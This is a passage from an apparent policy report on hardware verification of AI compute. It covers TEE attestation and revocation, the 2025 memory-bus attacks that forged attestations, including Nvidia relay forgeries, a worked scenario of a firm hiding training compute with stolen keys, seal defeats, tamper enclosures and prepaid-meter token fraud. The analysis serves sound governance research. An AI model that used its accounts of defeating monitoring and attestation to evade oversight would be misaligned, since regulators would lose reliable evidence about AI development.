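The usual defence ties the report to the connection. Before attesting, the TEE creates a key pair for the encrypted connection and includes the public key in the report. The verifier then communicates only with whoever holds the matching private key. A machine in the middle can forward the report but can't read anything that follows, because the private key is inside the TEE. Designs differ in how long this tie lasts. In one design, which *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*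 classes as long-lived, the machine attests only when it applies for its certificate. If somebody later copied the private key out of the TEE, the copy would work until the certificate expired or its issuer revoked it.

A report can also be tied to a particular chip. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, proposes that the organisation running a group of servers sign a certificate for each processor's unique ID. The verifier compares the ID in the report with the ID in the certificate and rejects reports from machines outside the organisation. In tests on rented Intel servers, the comparison added about 5 milliseconds. The Arm version ran only in an emulator because no production hardware was available. Intel and AMD have similar schemes for their own processors. AMD can give a cloud company its own attestation key, and Intel lets owners sign statements about which machines are theirs.

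Without such a certificate, a verifier can identify the type of chip but not whose it is. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, gives Google's cloud as an example. Google publishes the firmware for its protected virtual machines but doesn't sign anything that links an Intel attestation to its own buildings. The engineer could run the same firmware on a server in a basement and produce a report that looks exactly like one from Google.

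### Cancelling an attestation key

Manufacturers can cancel a single key by revoking its certificate. This works only if verifiers check for revocation, and Birkholz and colleagues make verifiers responsible for checking the whole chain of certificates up to the manufacturer. Websites use the same kind of certificates, and revocation checks on those also sometimes fail or never happen.

Requiring a minimum firmware version cancels many keys at once. Sakurai notes that on the main server TEEs, the attestation key changes with every security update. After a fix, verifiers can refuse reports signed with the older keys, which shuts out every machine whose owner hasn't updated. This works only if an update can repair the flaw, as was possible after BadRAM, a 2024 attack that broke AMD's protections with $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek. But manufacturers can be slow to apply the rule.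 After researchers disclosed a flaw in 2022, vulnerable machines kept their "trusted" status for months, according to the security blog Unmitigated Risk.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) undermines minimum firmware versions more directly. It describes a software-only attack that extracts the root secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan server processors derive their attestation keys. Anyone with that secret can apparently also derive the key for a firmware version that the machine has never installed, so a report signed with the newest key would no longer prove that the owner had updated the firmware.

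An organisation can also keep its own list of cancelled machines. Sakurai argues that this is faster than waiting for the manufacturer, which must receive a report of the theft and act on it. Adding a machine and publishing the list took less than 10 milliseconds of computing, so nearly all the delay would come from people deciding what to do.

### Cancelling a member without a name

Certificates and chip IDs let a verifier follow one machine from report to report, which some users consider a breach of privacy. Direct anonymous attestation prevents this tracking by using group signatures. Each machine has its own secret, but all share one public key, so a verifier learns only that a genuine machine in the group signed. Intel used such a scheme, EPID, on early machines with its SGX TEE. The issuer can't revoke a machine by name, because the signatures don't identify which machine made them.

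In a typical scheme, a machine with the secret number f picks a new number B for each signature and publishes B together with K:

K = B<sup>f</sup> mod p

Here p is a large prime, and "mod p" means the remainder after dividing by p. The machine adds a proof that f belongs to a real member, without revealing f. In a toy version with p = 23 and f = 6, one signature might use B = 5, which gives K = 8, and the next B = 7, which gives K = 4. With numbers of realistic size, nobody can work out f from these pairs or tell that they came from the same machine.

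If a stolen secret turns up on the internet, the issuer puts it on a revocation list. Verifiers then test every signature against the list. For example, for the secret 6 they compute 5<sup>6</sup> mod 23, get 8, and reject the signature.

A thief who keeps the secret private never appears on that list. The issuer can instead list a suspicious signature, such as the pair 5 and 8, and require every machine to prove that its own secret did not produce it. The thief can't do this, but every honest machine must supply one proof per entry, so a list of 10,000 entries requires 10,000 proofs for each attestation. Somebody also has to recognise the forgery first, although it looks like any other report. If nobody can, the only remaining option is to cancel the whole group, including its honest members.

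A verifier can recover some control by requiring every machine to use the same B for a month. Each machine's K then stays the same in all its reports to that verifier during the month, so K works as a pseudonym. If someone used one stolen secret to sign for 1,000 machines, the same K would appear 1,000 times. A regulator that counts chips would probably prefer plain IDs anyway.

### The attacks of 2025

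*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that equipment for tapping a server's memory cost around $170,000. Three attacks published in September and October 2025 brought the cost below $1,000. All three exploit the fact that current server TEEs always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same encrypted text. Intel accepted this weakness so that it could expand protected memory on its servers from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

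Battering RAM, an attack by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, was the cheapest of the attacks. KU Leuven puts the hardware cost at under 50 euros. On Intel machines, the researchers could read and change memory that SGX was supposed to protect. Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025) reports that on AMD machines they got an altered virtual machine to pass attestation as genuine. KU Leuven says that maintenance staff could carry out the attack without leaving a trace.

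In WireTap, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University obtained an SGX signing key in under 45 minutes, which let them forge SGX reports. They used a forged report to join the test version of a blockchain called Secret Network, which then sent them the secret that protected its users' data.

TEE.fail, from largely the same team, extended the method to newer memory and to TDX. Chuang and colleagues took the key from a machine that had Intel's highest trust status, "UpToDate", so requiring a minimum firmware version would not have excluded it. According to the Ritual engineer's essay, they then forged a report with nonsensical measurements, which still passed at that level. The essay puts the time needed at about 15 minutes, while Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes a three-minute attack. The attacker must also control the operating system,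 which the owner of a server normally does.

| Attack | Target | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained | Nvidia's attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, older memory | Under 50 euros | Access to protected memory; a false AMD attestation | No test reported |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX, older memory | Under $1,000 | A key for signing SGX reports | No test reported |
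| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, newer memory | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; other secret keys from AMD virtual machines | Passed by programs with no protection |
| EPYC Milan attack (2026) | AMD attestation keys | None; software only | The root secret behind the keys | No test reported |

TEE.fail matters most for AI because of its effect on Nvidia's attestation. Chuang and colleagues used a relay attack, in which they forged the main processor's half of the exchange and passed off a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer as their own. Two services, one of them a front end for a language model, then passed Nvidia's attestation while running without a TEE. Chuang and colleagues don't report taking a key from an Nvidia chip.

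Nvidia's own keys may be harder to steal this way, because the H100's memory sits inside the same package as the chip, and Gu and colleagues think trying to probe it would probably destroy the silicon. But an attacker doesn't need Nvidia's key as long as the AI chip depends on the main processor to show which machine it belongs to.

### The chipmakers' answer

Intel, AMD and Nvidia exclude physical attacks of this kind from what their TEEs are meant to withstand. In response to the first two attacks, Intel said it would not issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw, and its *TEE.fail* (2025) left that position unchanged. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations. Nvidia's position is documented only in press coverage, such as Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting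 secure enclave defenses* (2025).

Intel says that an integrity feature on some of its newer processors adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. But it told the TEE.fail researchers that no update to the processor's internal code can change how the memory encryption works. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for new hardware that fixes the problem.

In the meantime, Intel advises anyone who relies on an attestation to find out how well the machine is physically protected. This is reasonable for a hospital renting a server from a large cloud company, which has guards and little reason to attack its own customers. Blockchain networks mostly couldn't follow the advice, because they had let strangers join with only a valid attestation. According to the Ritual engineer's essay, every network that published a response to the attacks either added a list of approved operators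 or already had one.

A list of approved operators doesn't help a regulator who suspects the operator. Sakurai's scheme explicitly excludes attackers who have access to the organisation's own machines, and an AI company has access to all of its machines. The regulator could sign the list of chip IDs itself, but that would only show which building a chip belongs in, and the company could still attack the chip there.

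### One stolen key in a count of computing work

O'Gara and colleagues suggest that AI hardware could send regulators verifiable reports of how much computing a developer has used. Ansari points out that the EU, the US and the UK currently have no independent technical way to check the figures developers supply.

Suppose a company has 10,000 AI chips in 1,250 servers. Each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, so together they perform about 3.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> a day. After 29 days of continuous training, the company passes 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Every day, the TEE on each server's main processor signs a report of the work its eight chips have done.

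If the reports are anonymous, the company can defeat the whole scheme with one stolen key by using it to sign 1,250 reports of idle chips. If each report carries a processor ID, one stolen key hides only one server, or 0.08% of the work. Stealing all 1,250 keys at 15 minutes each would take about 312 hours, or roughly ten working days for four teams, plus the time to open and close the servers. Processor IDs make cheating slower and mean that more people are involved who might talk, but a determined company could still do it.

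A shared list of IDs would reveal a company that invented servers or reported the same one twice, but not one that hid working servers by suppressing their true reports and sending only forged ones that say they are idle. To detect that, the regulator needs evidence that doesn't come from the servers. Ansari rates coarse monitoring of a site's electricity use as deployable today. Power data alone can't distinguish AI training from a weather simulation, but it could show that 10,000 supposedly idle chips are drawing several megawatts.

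Cancelling the stolen keys would be quick compared with discovering the theft. Suppose the electricity figures expose the company after 90 days, the manufacturer takes 30 days to revoke the certificates, and verifiers download a new list once a week. The keys then work for up to 127 days. If the regulator keeps its own list and updates it within a day, they work for up to 91 days, long enough for the company to perform about 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, three times the EU's level. The overrun is calculated from when the issuer decides to cancel, so it leaves out the 90 days before discovery, when most of these operations would take place.

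Discovery could take much longer. According to CyberInsider, the TEE.fail researchers notified the manufacturers between April and August 2025, and the public learned of the attack on 28 October. For at least two months, most verifiers had no reason to suspect that an "UpToDate" machine could produce a false attestation.

After the cancellation, the regulator also has to decide which earlier reports to believe. Reports it received before the theft are still sound, but it may not know when the theft took place. Issuing a new key does not solve the problem. Resetting an Intel server gives it a new identity and makes statements about the old one worthless, but the processor still has the same weakness, and the owner can take the new key in the same way. The regulator could reject every affected processor model, but Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 among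 them, so this would also exclude many honest companies.

Sakurai writes that the manufacturer knows each machine's attestation key or the secret behind it. The Ritual engineer speculates that the US government could legally compel Intel or AMD to hand over such keys. If so, the US could forge reports from machines in other countries, and a rival government would have little reason to accept attestation as neutral evidence in an international agreement.

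Ansari argues that hardware for governing AI doesn't need to be impossible to break into, as long as a break-in leaves evidence, which is roughly the standard that nuclear inspectors apply. Attestation on today's servers doesn't meet even this standard, because a report signed with a stolen key looks the same as a real one. The evidence would have to be on the machine, such as a broken seal on the server's case.

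## Tests of seals, coded locks and tamper-resistant enclosures

A broken seal on a server's case could show a regulator that somebody had opened it to steal a key, provided the owner couldn't put the seal back. A lock is meant to keep people out, but a seal only records that somebody went in, and anyone with wire cutters can remove it. A monotonic counter works like a lock, because the chip refuses a licence it has already accepted, whereas the digital coin of Chaum, Fiat and Naor lets a second spending go through and the bank detects it later, as with a seal.

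### How nuclear inspectors use a seal

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Its main seal, in use since the 1960s, is a copper and brass button no larger than a coin. According to the IAEA's *small device big effect*, the agency verified more than 17,000 passive seals (seals that need no power) in 2021. The anthropologist Anna Weichselbraun did fieldwork at the agency for *Of Broken Seals and Broken Promises* (2019), and followed the metal seal through its life:

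1. Technicians drop hot solder inside the cap and scratch it by hand as it hardens. The scratches and a stamped serial number give the seal a unique identity.
2. Other technicians photograph the parts and store the pictures in a database in Vienna.
3. At the nuclear site, an inspector loops a wire around the door handle or container, ties it inside the seal and snaps the cap over the knot. The cap won't come off again in one piece.
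4. Up to three years later, an inspector checks the wire, cuts it and takes the seal back to Vienna. Technicians open it with a special cutter and compare the scratches with the photograph.

The authoritative record is in Vienna, so the site's owner can't roll it back. A seal costs up to $40, most of which pays for keeping that record, while the metal costs about $3.

Some seals come back "unverified", perhaps because a machine hit them or the inspector tied a slip knot. If such a seal protected a large amount of nuclear material, inspectors review camera footage, return to the site and count the material again. Recounting AI chips can show that they are all still there, but not what they computed while they were unsealed.

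Seals are also slow to reveal tampering. If inspectors visited a data centre every 90 days and the laboratory then took ten days to examine the seals, an owner who opened a server just after a visit would have 100 days before anyone knew. The IAEA is introducing a new seal that inspectors can check on the spot with a handheld reader, and Nuclear Engineering International reports that the agency plans to replace all the old metal ones with it. At the data centre, this would shorten the delay from 100 days to 90.

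The agency's technicians consider the metal seal robust because nobody has defeated it in more than 40 years. Weichselbraun notes that seal experts dispute this because a successful defeat, by definition, goes unnoticed.

### What Los Alamos found

An attacker defeats a seal by opening and reclosing it, or by replacing it with a counterfeit, without the inspector noticing. A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States spent about 15 years trying to do this. *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) reports that the team defeated all 244 of the designs it studied most closely, using low-tech methods. The figures below are for the fastest attack on each seal by one well-practised person.

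| | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Time to carry out the attack | 43 seconds | 1.4 minutes |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $5 | $78 |
| Cost of repeating it on another seal of the same design | 9 cents | 62 cents |
| Time to devise the attack | 12 minutes | 2.3 hours |

Expensive seals were almost no more secure than cheap ones. The most expensive cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest, yet each extra dollar added only about 0.3 seconds to the time an attacker needed. The team's slides, *cargo security issues 2006* (2006), state that more than half of the seals were in critical use and about 19% had a role in nuclear safeguards. Two other reports from the laboratory, *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* and Johnston and Garcia's *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, cover 79 and 94 seals, all of which the researchers also defeated.

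The evidence that inspectors would miss the attacks is weaker than the evidence on speed. The team devised 393 attacks and tested 7% of them blind with the people who used or inspected the seals. It tested another 7% less formally by having those people examine attacked seals. For 52%, the team convinced the users with a demonstration or briefing. For the remaining 34%, it had nobody to test against and relied on its own judgement.

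Johnston mainly blames the way people use seals. Inspectors often don't know what an attacked seal looks like, so he recommends showing them samples and letting them practise. About 60% of the attacks had simple, cheap countermeasures, which more often changed how people fit and inspect the seal than the seal itself. Another 27% had feasible countermeasures that were more difficult or expensive. The laboratory's guide, *Tamper Indicating Seals* (2006), likewise describes defeating a seal as mostly a matter of fooling people.

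Johnston also finds a flaw in the basic design of ordinary seals. They have to preserve the sign of tampering until an inspector arrives, which gives the intruder time to hide the sign or replace the seal with a counterfeit. His team built nearly two dozen prototypes of an "anti-evidence" seal, which holds secret information from the start and erases it when somebody tampers. The intruder then has no sign to hide and would have to recreate the erased information. Johnston expects these seals to be much more secure, though he is judging his own team's invention.

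These results are a reason for caution about using seals on AI servers. If a company had 10,000 chips in 1,250 servers, each with a seal as weak as the median seal tested, a practised employee could open and reseal every server in about 15 hours, using less than $120 of materials. Extracting the attestation keys would take far longer than getting past the seals.

### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

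A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded switch inside an American nuclear weapon that prevents it from being armed until someone enters the right code. The United States began fitting PALs in the early 1960s, partly because it kept weapons at allied bases. American inspectors had found allied aircraft ready for take-off with a foreign pilot and live nuclear weapons on board, guarded by a single young American sentry. With PALs, allies could hold the weapons but couldn't arm them without a code held by American commanders.

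The Nuclear Weapon Archive lists successive types of coded lock for nuclear weapons, from a mechanical combination lock to electrical switches with four-digit and later six-digit codes. From the later four-digit models onwards, the switch allowed only a limited number of tries before it locked. Because a thief could wire around the switch, designers buried it deep in the weapon and, on later types, added a protective skin. Breaking through the skin or entering too many wrong codes would disable the weapon until the factory rebuilt it.

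The public can't check how well permissive action links (PALs) work, because the designs and any tests are secret. According to a popular story, the launch code for American missiles was once eight zeros. *The secret code is 00000000* (Bellovin, 2004) explains that people who tell this story confuse PALs with other systems for controlling the use of weapons, so the story isn't evidence about PALs either way.

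A permissive action link (PAL) resembles a licensed chip in that the people holding the device need permission from somebody elsewhere, and the designers expect them to try to get round that requirement. But unlike a single-use permission, a PAL code keeps working until somebody changes it, so anyone who overhears it can use it again.

Locking after a few wrong tries makes sense for a six-digit code, which has only a million possibilities. With ten tries, a thief has a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing the code. A chip that checks digital signatures doesn't need this protection, because guessing a valid signature is practically impossible. If the chip did lock permanently, a hacker could permanently disable a company's chips by sending them false licences. It would be safer for the chip to reject bad licences and keep waiting for a good one.

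The circumstances of nuclear weapons and AI chips differ even more. Nuclear weapons are few and under guard, and the government that owns them also controls the codes. The PAL may need to hold only until the guards recover a stolen weapon. AI chips number in the millions and belong to the companies that a regulator wants to restrain. A company can try for years to defeat the lock in its own laboratory, and can ruin a hundred chips while learning how to unlock the rest.

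### An enclosure that reacts to a break-in

Petrie and colleagues want AI chips to react to tampering immediately. In their FlexHEG design, the AI chip and its guarantee processor share an enclosure with a fine conductor running back and forth around it. Sensors measure the conductor's capacitance or resistance, which changes if a drill or probe disturbs it. Other sensors can detect radiation, lasers, sudden heating and voltage disturbances. A battery keeps the sensors working when the owner unplugs the chip, and if the battery also loses power, the enclosure responds as it would to a break-in.

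The enclosure responds to tampering by wiping the secret keys, which has the same effect as Johnston's anti-evidence. The next time a verifier sends a nonce, the chip has no key to sign with, so a regulator can detect the tampering remotely. Because a chip that can't sign may still be able to compute, the enclosure also disables it by burning a large number of fuses, possibly thousands or millions, spread through its circuits. Each burnt fuse would stop a part such as a multiplier. Capacitors next to the fuses hold enough energy to burn them, so cutting the power wouldn't prevent this. It remains an open question whether an attacker with an automated focused ion beam could repair the fuses quickly.

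Sealed modules have protected cryptographic processors for over 20 years. In 2024, IBM and Private Machines were selling modules certified at the highest level (level 4) of FIPS 140-3, a US standard that includes an assessment of physical defences. Based on the published literature, Petrie and colleagues (2024) consider the best enclosures very difficult to get past. They leave open whether a state could do so, and how much each further break-in would cost once it had learned how.

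AI chips are also harder to enclose than these modules because they have more connections and give off far more heat. Petrie and colleagues calculate the effect of cooling a 700-watt chip of 820 square millimetres through a copper wall 2 centimetres thick. The temperature difference across the wall is

(700 × 0.02) / (0.00082 × 401) ≈ 42 °C

where 401 is the thermal conductivity of copper. With the outside at 20 °C, the chip would run at about 62 °C, which is acceptable. A chip of the same size that gave off twice the heat would reach about 105 °C, so it would need a thinner wall or liquid cooling inside the enclosure.

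A single enclosure for a whole server would be quicker to design. But chips often fail, and a technician would have to open the enclosure to replace one. An attacker would also get eight chips from one break-in.

### Fingerprints from manufacturing flaws

A physical unclonable function uses a chip's manufacturing flaws as a fingerprint, so the chip doesn't have to store its key. Sandia National Laboratories, which supplies seal technology to the IAEA, has built a seal that uses this principle. Nextgov's *Physical security tech goes nuclear* (2015) describes a prototype slightly bigger than a credit card, whose electrical resistance changes if someone tries to lift or slide it. According to Sandia, the device has helped protect dismantled nuclear weapons stored in crates under treaties.

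The fingerprint also changes slightly when nobody has tampered with it. Suppose a chip compares 256 pairs of tiny circuits and records a 1 or a 0 for each pair, depending on which circuit is faster. If two circuits are closely matched, heat or age can reverse the result. If 10 bits flip on a hot day, the chip has to correct 10 errors to recover its key. It would then also recover the key after a careful break-in that flipped only 10 bits. Correcting fewer errors would detect that break-in, but it would lock out an honest owner on the hot day.

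Ansari lists these fingerprints as a possible way to identify chips in an international registry, but says their security and feasibility need more research. They are hard to use on AI chips because the chips run hot and their temperature changes with the workload.

### When the alarm is false

A false alarm ruins the chip in a FlexHEG enclosure, whereas with an ordinary seal it means extra work for an inspector. Petrie and colleagues include a tolerable rate of false alarms among their design goals but set no figure. They say the rate will depend on how engineers calibrate the sensors and needs thorough testing.

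Even a low false-alarm rate would destroy many lawful chips if enclosures were widely used. Suppose a million chips have enclosures and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm in a year. False alarms would then destroy about 1,000 lawful chips annually. If owners also tampered with 100 chips that year, the regulator would see about 1,100 alarms, ten out of eleven of them false. It couldn't treat an alarm as proof of cheating, and it would have to examine the dead chips before letting their owners replace them.

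False alarms could also occur in many chips at once. If the cooling failed in a hall with 10,000 chips, the temperature sensors in every chip might react. A saboteur could cause this deliberately, so Petrie and colleagues also require that nobody be able to trigger the response on a large scale.

A milder design could wipe the keys at the first sign of tampering and burn the fuses only when several sensors detect it. After a false alarm, an inspector could check the chip and install new keys. But a real intruder would have more time to find the fuse circuit and disconnect it before it fired.

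### Evidence or prevention

Because no enclosure is perfect, Ansari argues that the standard should depend on the attacker. Companies trying to avoid fees or reporting rules will mostly attack the software, and existing protections can in principle stop them. Well-funded groups outside government can measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage, so the hardware has to make this cost more than obeying the rules. States can take chips apart in specialised laboratories. Ansari thinks preventing that is unrealistic, but also that a state couldn't afford to do it to thousands of chips, and that inspectors could later find the damage. (He considers a back door added in the factory a more serious threat from states. A seal fitted afterwards wouldn't reveal it, since nobody would need to open anything.)

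Inspectors have an advantage because someone who wants a large amount of unlicensed computing has to tamper with many chips, and an inspector needs to find only one. If a company has opened 1,000 of its 10,000 chips and an inspector examines 30 at random, the chance of missing all the opened ones is 0.9<sup>30</sup>, or about 4%. If the inspector recognises tampering in only half of the opened chips, the chance rises to 0.95<sup>30</sup>, or about 21%, and examining 62 chips brings it back to 4%. But if the company can reseal its chips perfectly, as the Los Alamos team believed it could do with all the seals it studied, no number of inspections will help. The case for tamper evidence therefore depends on better seals and better-trained inspectors than the ones Los Alamos studied.

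Seals that only leave evidence of tampering are also cheaper and quicker to introduce. They probably need no battery and can't destroy anything. Petrie and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could add them to existing H100s, but recommend them only where inspectors can reach the chips and nobody has to stop misuse immediately.

Iran is the best-documented case of an owner who was willing to be detected removing seals. In 2004 it removed seals that it had voluntarily allowed on centrifuges for enriching uranium. The IAEA reported that it could no longer monitor the centrifuges effectively, but Weichselbraun recounts that there was little public reaction. Iran then accepted seals again while it negotiated with France, Germany and Britain. On 1 August 2005 it wrote to the agency that it would resume work at Isfahan, and by 10 August it had broken the remaining seals there. The agency could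 still monitor the plant this time, yet the reaction was much stronger. The IAEA's board met in emergency session and in September found Iran in breach of its obligations. In January 2006 Iran broke more seals, at Natanz, and on 4 February the board referred the case to the UN Security Council.

Nobody doubted who had broken the seals, because Iran had announced it. The response depended on politics. Weichselbraun attributes the difference between 2004 and 2005 to the agreement Iran had made with the European governments in between, which turned a technical matter into a broken promise. Even then, the referral came nearly six months after the seals at Isfahan were gone.

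In six months, an AI company or a government running 10,000 chips continuously at 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second each could perform about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, six times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. A finished model can then be copied to another country in an afternoon, whereas Iran's plants stayed in place while diplomats argued.

Against an owner like this, only a device that stops the chip is much use. Short licences would stop the chips that the owner left sealed, and a FlexHEG enclosure is supposed to ruin any that the owner opened. This works until somebody learns to open the enclosure without setting it off, and a state could buy several hundred chips to practise on. Ansari expects such attacks to remain too expensive to repeat on thousands of chips, whereas at Los Alamos the typical attack on a seal cost nine cents to repeat. An enclosure is much harder to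 open than a seal, but whether it can restrain a state depends on the cost of the thousandth break-in, and Petrie and colleagues don't yet have an estimate of that.

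## Single-use tokens in daily service

Utilities have put tens of millions of prepaid electricity meters in the homes of people who would gain by cheating, while no company has yet sealed millions of AI chips in tamper-resistant enclosures. Most of these meters can't communicate with the utility. The customer buys a 20-digit number at a shop, at a cash machine or by phone, types it into the meter and gets, say, 50 kilowatt-hours. The number must work only once and only in that meter, and the meter has to check this by itself.

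Most such numbers follow the Standard Transfer Specification (STS), which grew out of South Africa's drive in the 1990s to connect millions of homes to electricity, many of them without an address or a credit record. Ross Anderson, a security engineer who worked on STS, tells its history in *Monitoring and Metering*. By December 2019, 68 million meters in 98 countries used STS.

### What the 20 digits contain

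The digits encode 66 bits. The STS Association's *Token Identifier (TID)* divides them as follows:

| Field | Bits | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Class and subclass | 6 | Type of token, such as electricity credit |
| Random number | 4 | Varies tokens that are otherwise alike |
| Identifier | 24 | Minute of issue |
| Amount | 16 | Units of electricity |
| Check code | 16 | Reveals a mistyped or false token |

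The identifier is the number of minutes since a base date, originally the start of 1993. A token issued at 15:49 on 11 December 2016 has the identifier 12,593,749.

The vending machine encrypts the token with a key that only one meter holds. It calculates each meter's key by encrypting the meter's number with a master key, called the vend key, so it doesn't need to store millions of keys. If a customer types the token into a neighbour's meter, the token decrypts to nonsense and the check code almost certainly won't match.

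A random guess has at best a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing a 16-bit check code. Someone typing a guess every 30 seconds would need about 23 days to make that many attempts, while software sending a thousand guesses a second to a chip would need about a minute. A chip licence arrives as a file, so it can include a full digital signature, but a typical 512-bit signature would add about 155 digits to an electricity token. STS therefore relies on secret keys shared between the seller and the meter, and anyone who steals the seller's key can make valid tokens.

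### How a meter recognises a used token

The meter keeps a short list of recent token identifiers. Suppose the list has room for three and holds 100, 140 and 180. The meter rejects 140 because it is on the list. It also rejects 90, which is older than everything on the list, because any record of its use would already have been dropped. It accepts 150 and drops 100 to make room. A genuine, unused token numbered 120 is now too old to load.

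This combines a spent list with a counter. A simple counter would also have rejected 150, so customers who entered two tokens in the wrong order would have had one refused. The list never grows, and the meter doesn't need a clock.

Some manufacturers got even this simple rule wrong. Anderson describes a meter that remembered only the last token, so customers could keep adding credit by alternating two used tokens. Another model allowed refunds but still accepted a copy of the refunded token. On a third, credit jumped to the maximum when the supply fell from 220 to 180 volts. Children in Soweto discovered this and threw steel chains over the power lines, which credited every such meter in the neighbourhood. Nobody had specified a low-voltage test, and the manufacturer had to remove and reprogram 100,000 meters. Petrie's security blocks have a safer default, because their allowance returns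 to zero when the power fails.

STS also has a kind of cancellation. The STS Association's *Token Types* lists a token that clears the credit in a meter, but somebody has to type it into the meter, and a customer the utility wants to cut off has no reason to do so.

### When the count ran out

A 24-bit count of minutes lasts just under 32 years, so the count that began in 1993 ended at 20:15 on 24 November 2024. The identifier then went back to zero, and as the STS Association's *Understanding the TID Rollover* explains, meters would reject every new token as old. Clearing the meter's list would fix this, but customers could then reuse any old tokens they had kept. Each meter therefore also needed a new key so that it could no longer read the old tokens. The customer had to type in two more 20-digit codes.

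*Eskom's R500-million fine frenzy* (MyBroadband, 2025) reports that more than 11 million meters in South Africa needed this change. Three weeks before the deadline, *Cogta committee concerned about looming deadline* (Parliament of South Africa, 2024) put the number still to be reset at just over 300,000, which was far too low. Three days after the deadline, the state power company, Eskom (2024), announced that it had converted all its prepaid customers, but the same statement showed that only about 5.5 million of the 7.25 million were using the new key. Eskom had apparently counted customers as converted once it had prepared their codes, even if nobody had typed them in.

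The remaining 1.7 million or so were mostly "zero buyers", who have a prepaid meter but don't buy electricity for it. MyBroadband gives a higher figure for meters that missed the date, with 1.9 million Eskom meters and 222,000 municipal ones.

These meters could no longer load newly issued tokens. Creamer Media's *Eskom finalises technical breakthrough enabling it to extend deadline for meter conversions* reported that Eskom had created key-change codes in advance so that it could still convert late meters. Eskom gave zero buyers until 13 December to come forward, and about 400,000 had started paying by then. Daily Maverick's *Eskom to get tough on illegal connections with fines and prosecution* (January 2025) put the number of converted customers at 5.64 million, leaving about 1.6 million unconverted. Eskom had fined around 100,000 people, normally R6,052 for a first offence, and 15,000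 had paid some or all of the fine. Honest customers also had to queue for hours at Eskom's offices, and one person died during the rush in Soweto.

Many of the households that missed the deadline probably noticed no difference, because they had wired around the meter. Others may have been buying tokens from illegal sellers. A meter with the old key would still accept tokens from anyone who had that key, provided the seller dated them before the deadline.

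The STS Association describes the limited count as a deliberate safeguard that forces utilities to renew their keys, in a statement that appears in e-mc2.gr's *Milestone for utility and municipality smart meter security*. Anderson remembers it as a compromise to fit everything into 20 digits. The designers had considered counting in two-minute units, which would have doubled the range but made it awkward to sell several tokens for one meter at once. Chip licences don't have to be short enough to type, so they could use a 64-bit count of minutes, which would last about 35 trillion years, though the fuses in Petrie's firmware design would run out far sooner.

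### Stolen vending machines and dishonest staff

Each early vending machine held the vend key for a neighbourhood. A thief who stole a machine could sell valid tokens for every meter there. Such thieves became known as ghost vendors, and the utility generally had to change the keys in all the local meters to shut one out.

The engineers limited how much a stolen machine could sell by putting a credit balance in its security chip. Each sale reduced the balance. When the operator banked the takings, it sent the machine a code that restored the balance. Utilities later moved the keys to central servers, which issue tokens in real time through shops, cash machines and phones. Eskom introduced its online system in 2008.

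In December 2024 Eskom disclosed that somebody had used that system to generate illegal tokens in bulk, and that it suspected its own staff of helping, according to MyBroadband's *Eskom prepaid electricity system breached* (2024). Anderson had expected the key change to make the last stolen machines useless, but the culprits had made tokens for both the old and the new keys, so the change didn't stop them. Eskom couldn't estimate its future losses because, as TechCentral reported, it didn't know how many illegal tokens were in circulation or how much electricity they were worth. The meters don't report which tokens they accept, and a printed token remains usable until its owner enters it or the meter stops accepting it.

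Eskom says it has dealt with the breach. It tightened access to its vending sites and introduced weekly checks for irregularities. In The Citizen's *Eskom confirms no new breaches of its online vending system (OVS)*, it describes vending fraud as very low, but this is Eskom's own assessment, made while the investigation was still going on.

Nobody outside the investigation can say how much the false tokens cost. Business Day's *The enemy within* (2025) attributes losses of at least R20 billion over three years to them, but that total is a sum of annual losses that include other crime, mainly electricity theft of every kind. Eskom lost 13.9 terawatt-hours to theft in its 2024 financial year, and *The R45-billion missing from Eskom's income statement* (McLeod, 2026) gives 13.1 terawatt-hours for the latest year. If token fraud has almost stopped, most of the theft must have taken other forms,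 such as bypassed meters and illegal connections.

A dispute in the Eastern Cape shows how hard it is to trace this fraud from sales figures. The King Sabata Dalindyebo municipality suspects that ghost vendors have cost it R132 million since early 2025, according to Daily Dispatch's *'Ghost vendors' bleeding Eastern Cape municipality dry* (2026). That equals the whole drop in its yearly electricity income, from about R300 million to R168 million, so it would include losses from any other cause. A former head of the municipality's accounts committee calls the explanation a decoy, because the vending system should reject unauthorised sales.

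South Africa is replacing these meters with connected ones. *Load Reduction Programme* (Ramokgopa, 2026) reports more than 380,000 installed by March 2026 and plans for over six million by 2029. Connected meters can report electricity use and take commands from the utility. Anderson warns that remote off-switches in every home would also let an enemy shut down a country's economy. Nvidia makes a similar objection to kill switches in chips.

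### Signing a token without seeing it

An STS token is made for one meter, so the seller can record who bought it. Blind signatures let an issuer limit a token to one use without knowing who spends it. Chaum, Fiat and Naor used them in their digital coins.

In a toy version with RSA, a common signature method, the issuer publishes two numbers, 33 and 3, and keeps a third, 7, secret. Every result is the remainder after dividing by 33.

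1. Alice picks a random token, 5, and a random mask, 2. She computes 5 × 2<sup>3</sup> = 40, which leaves 7, and sends 7 to the issuer.
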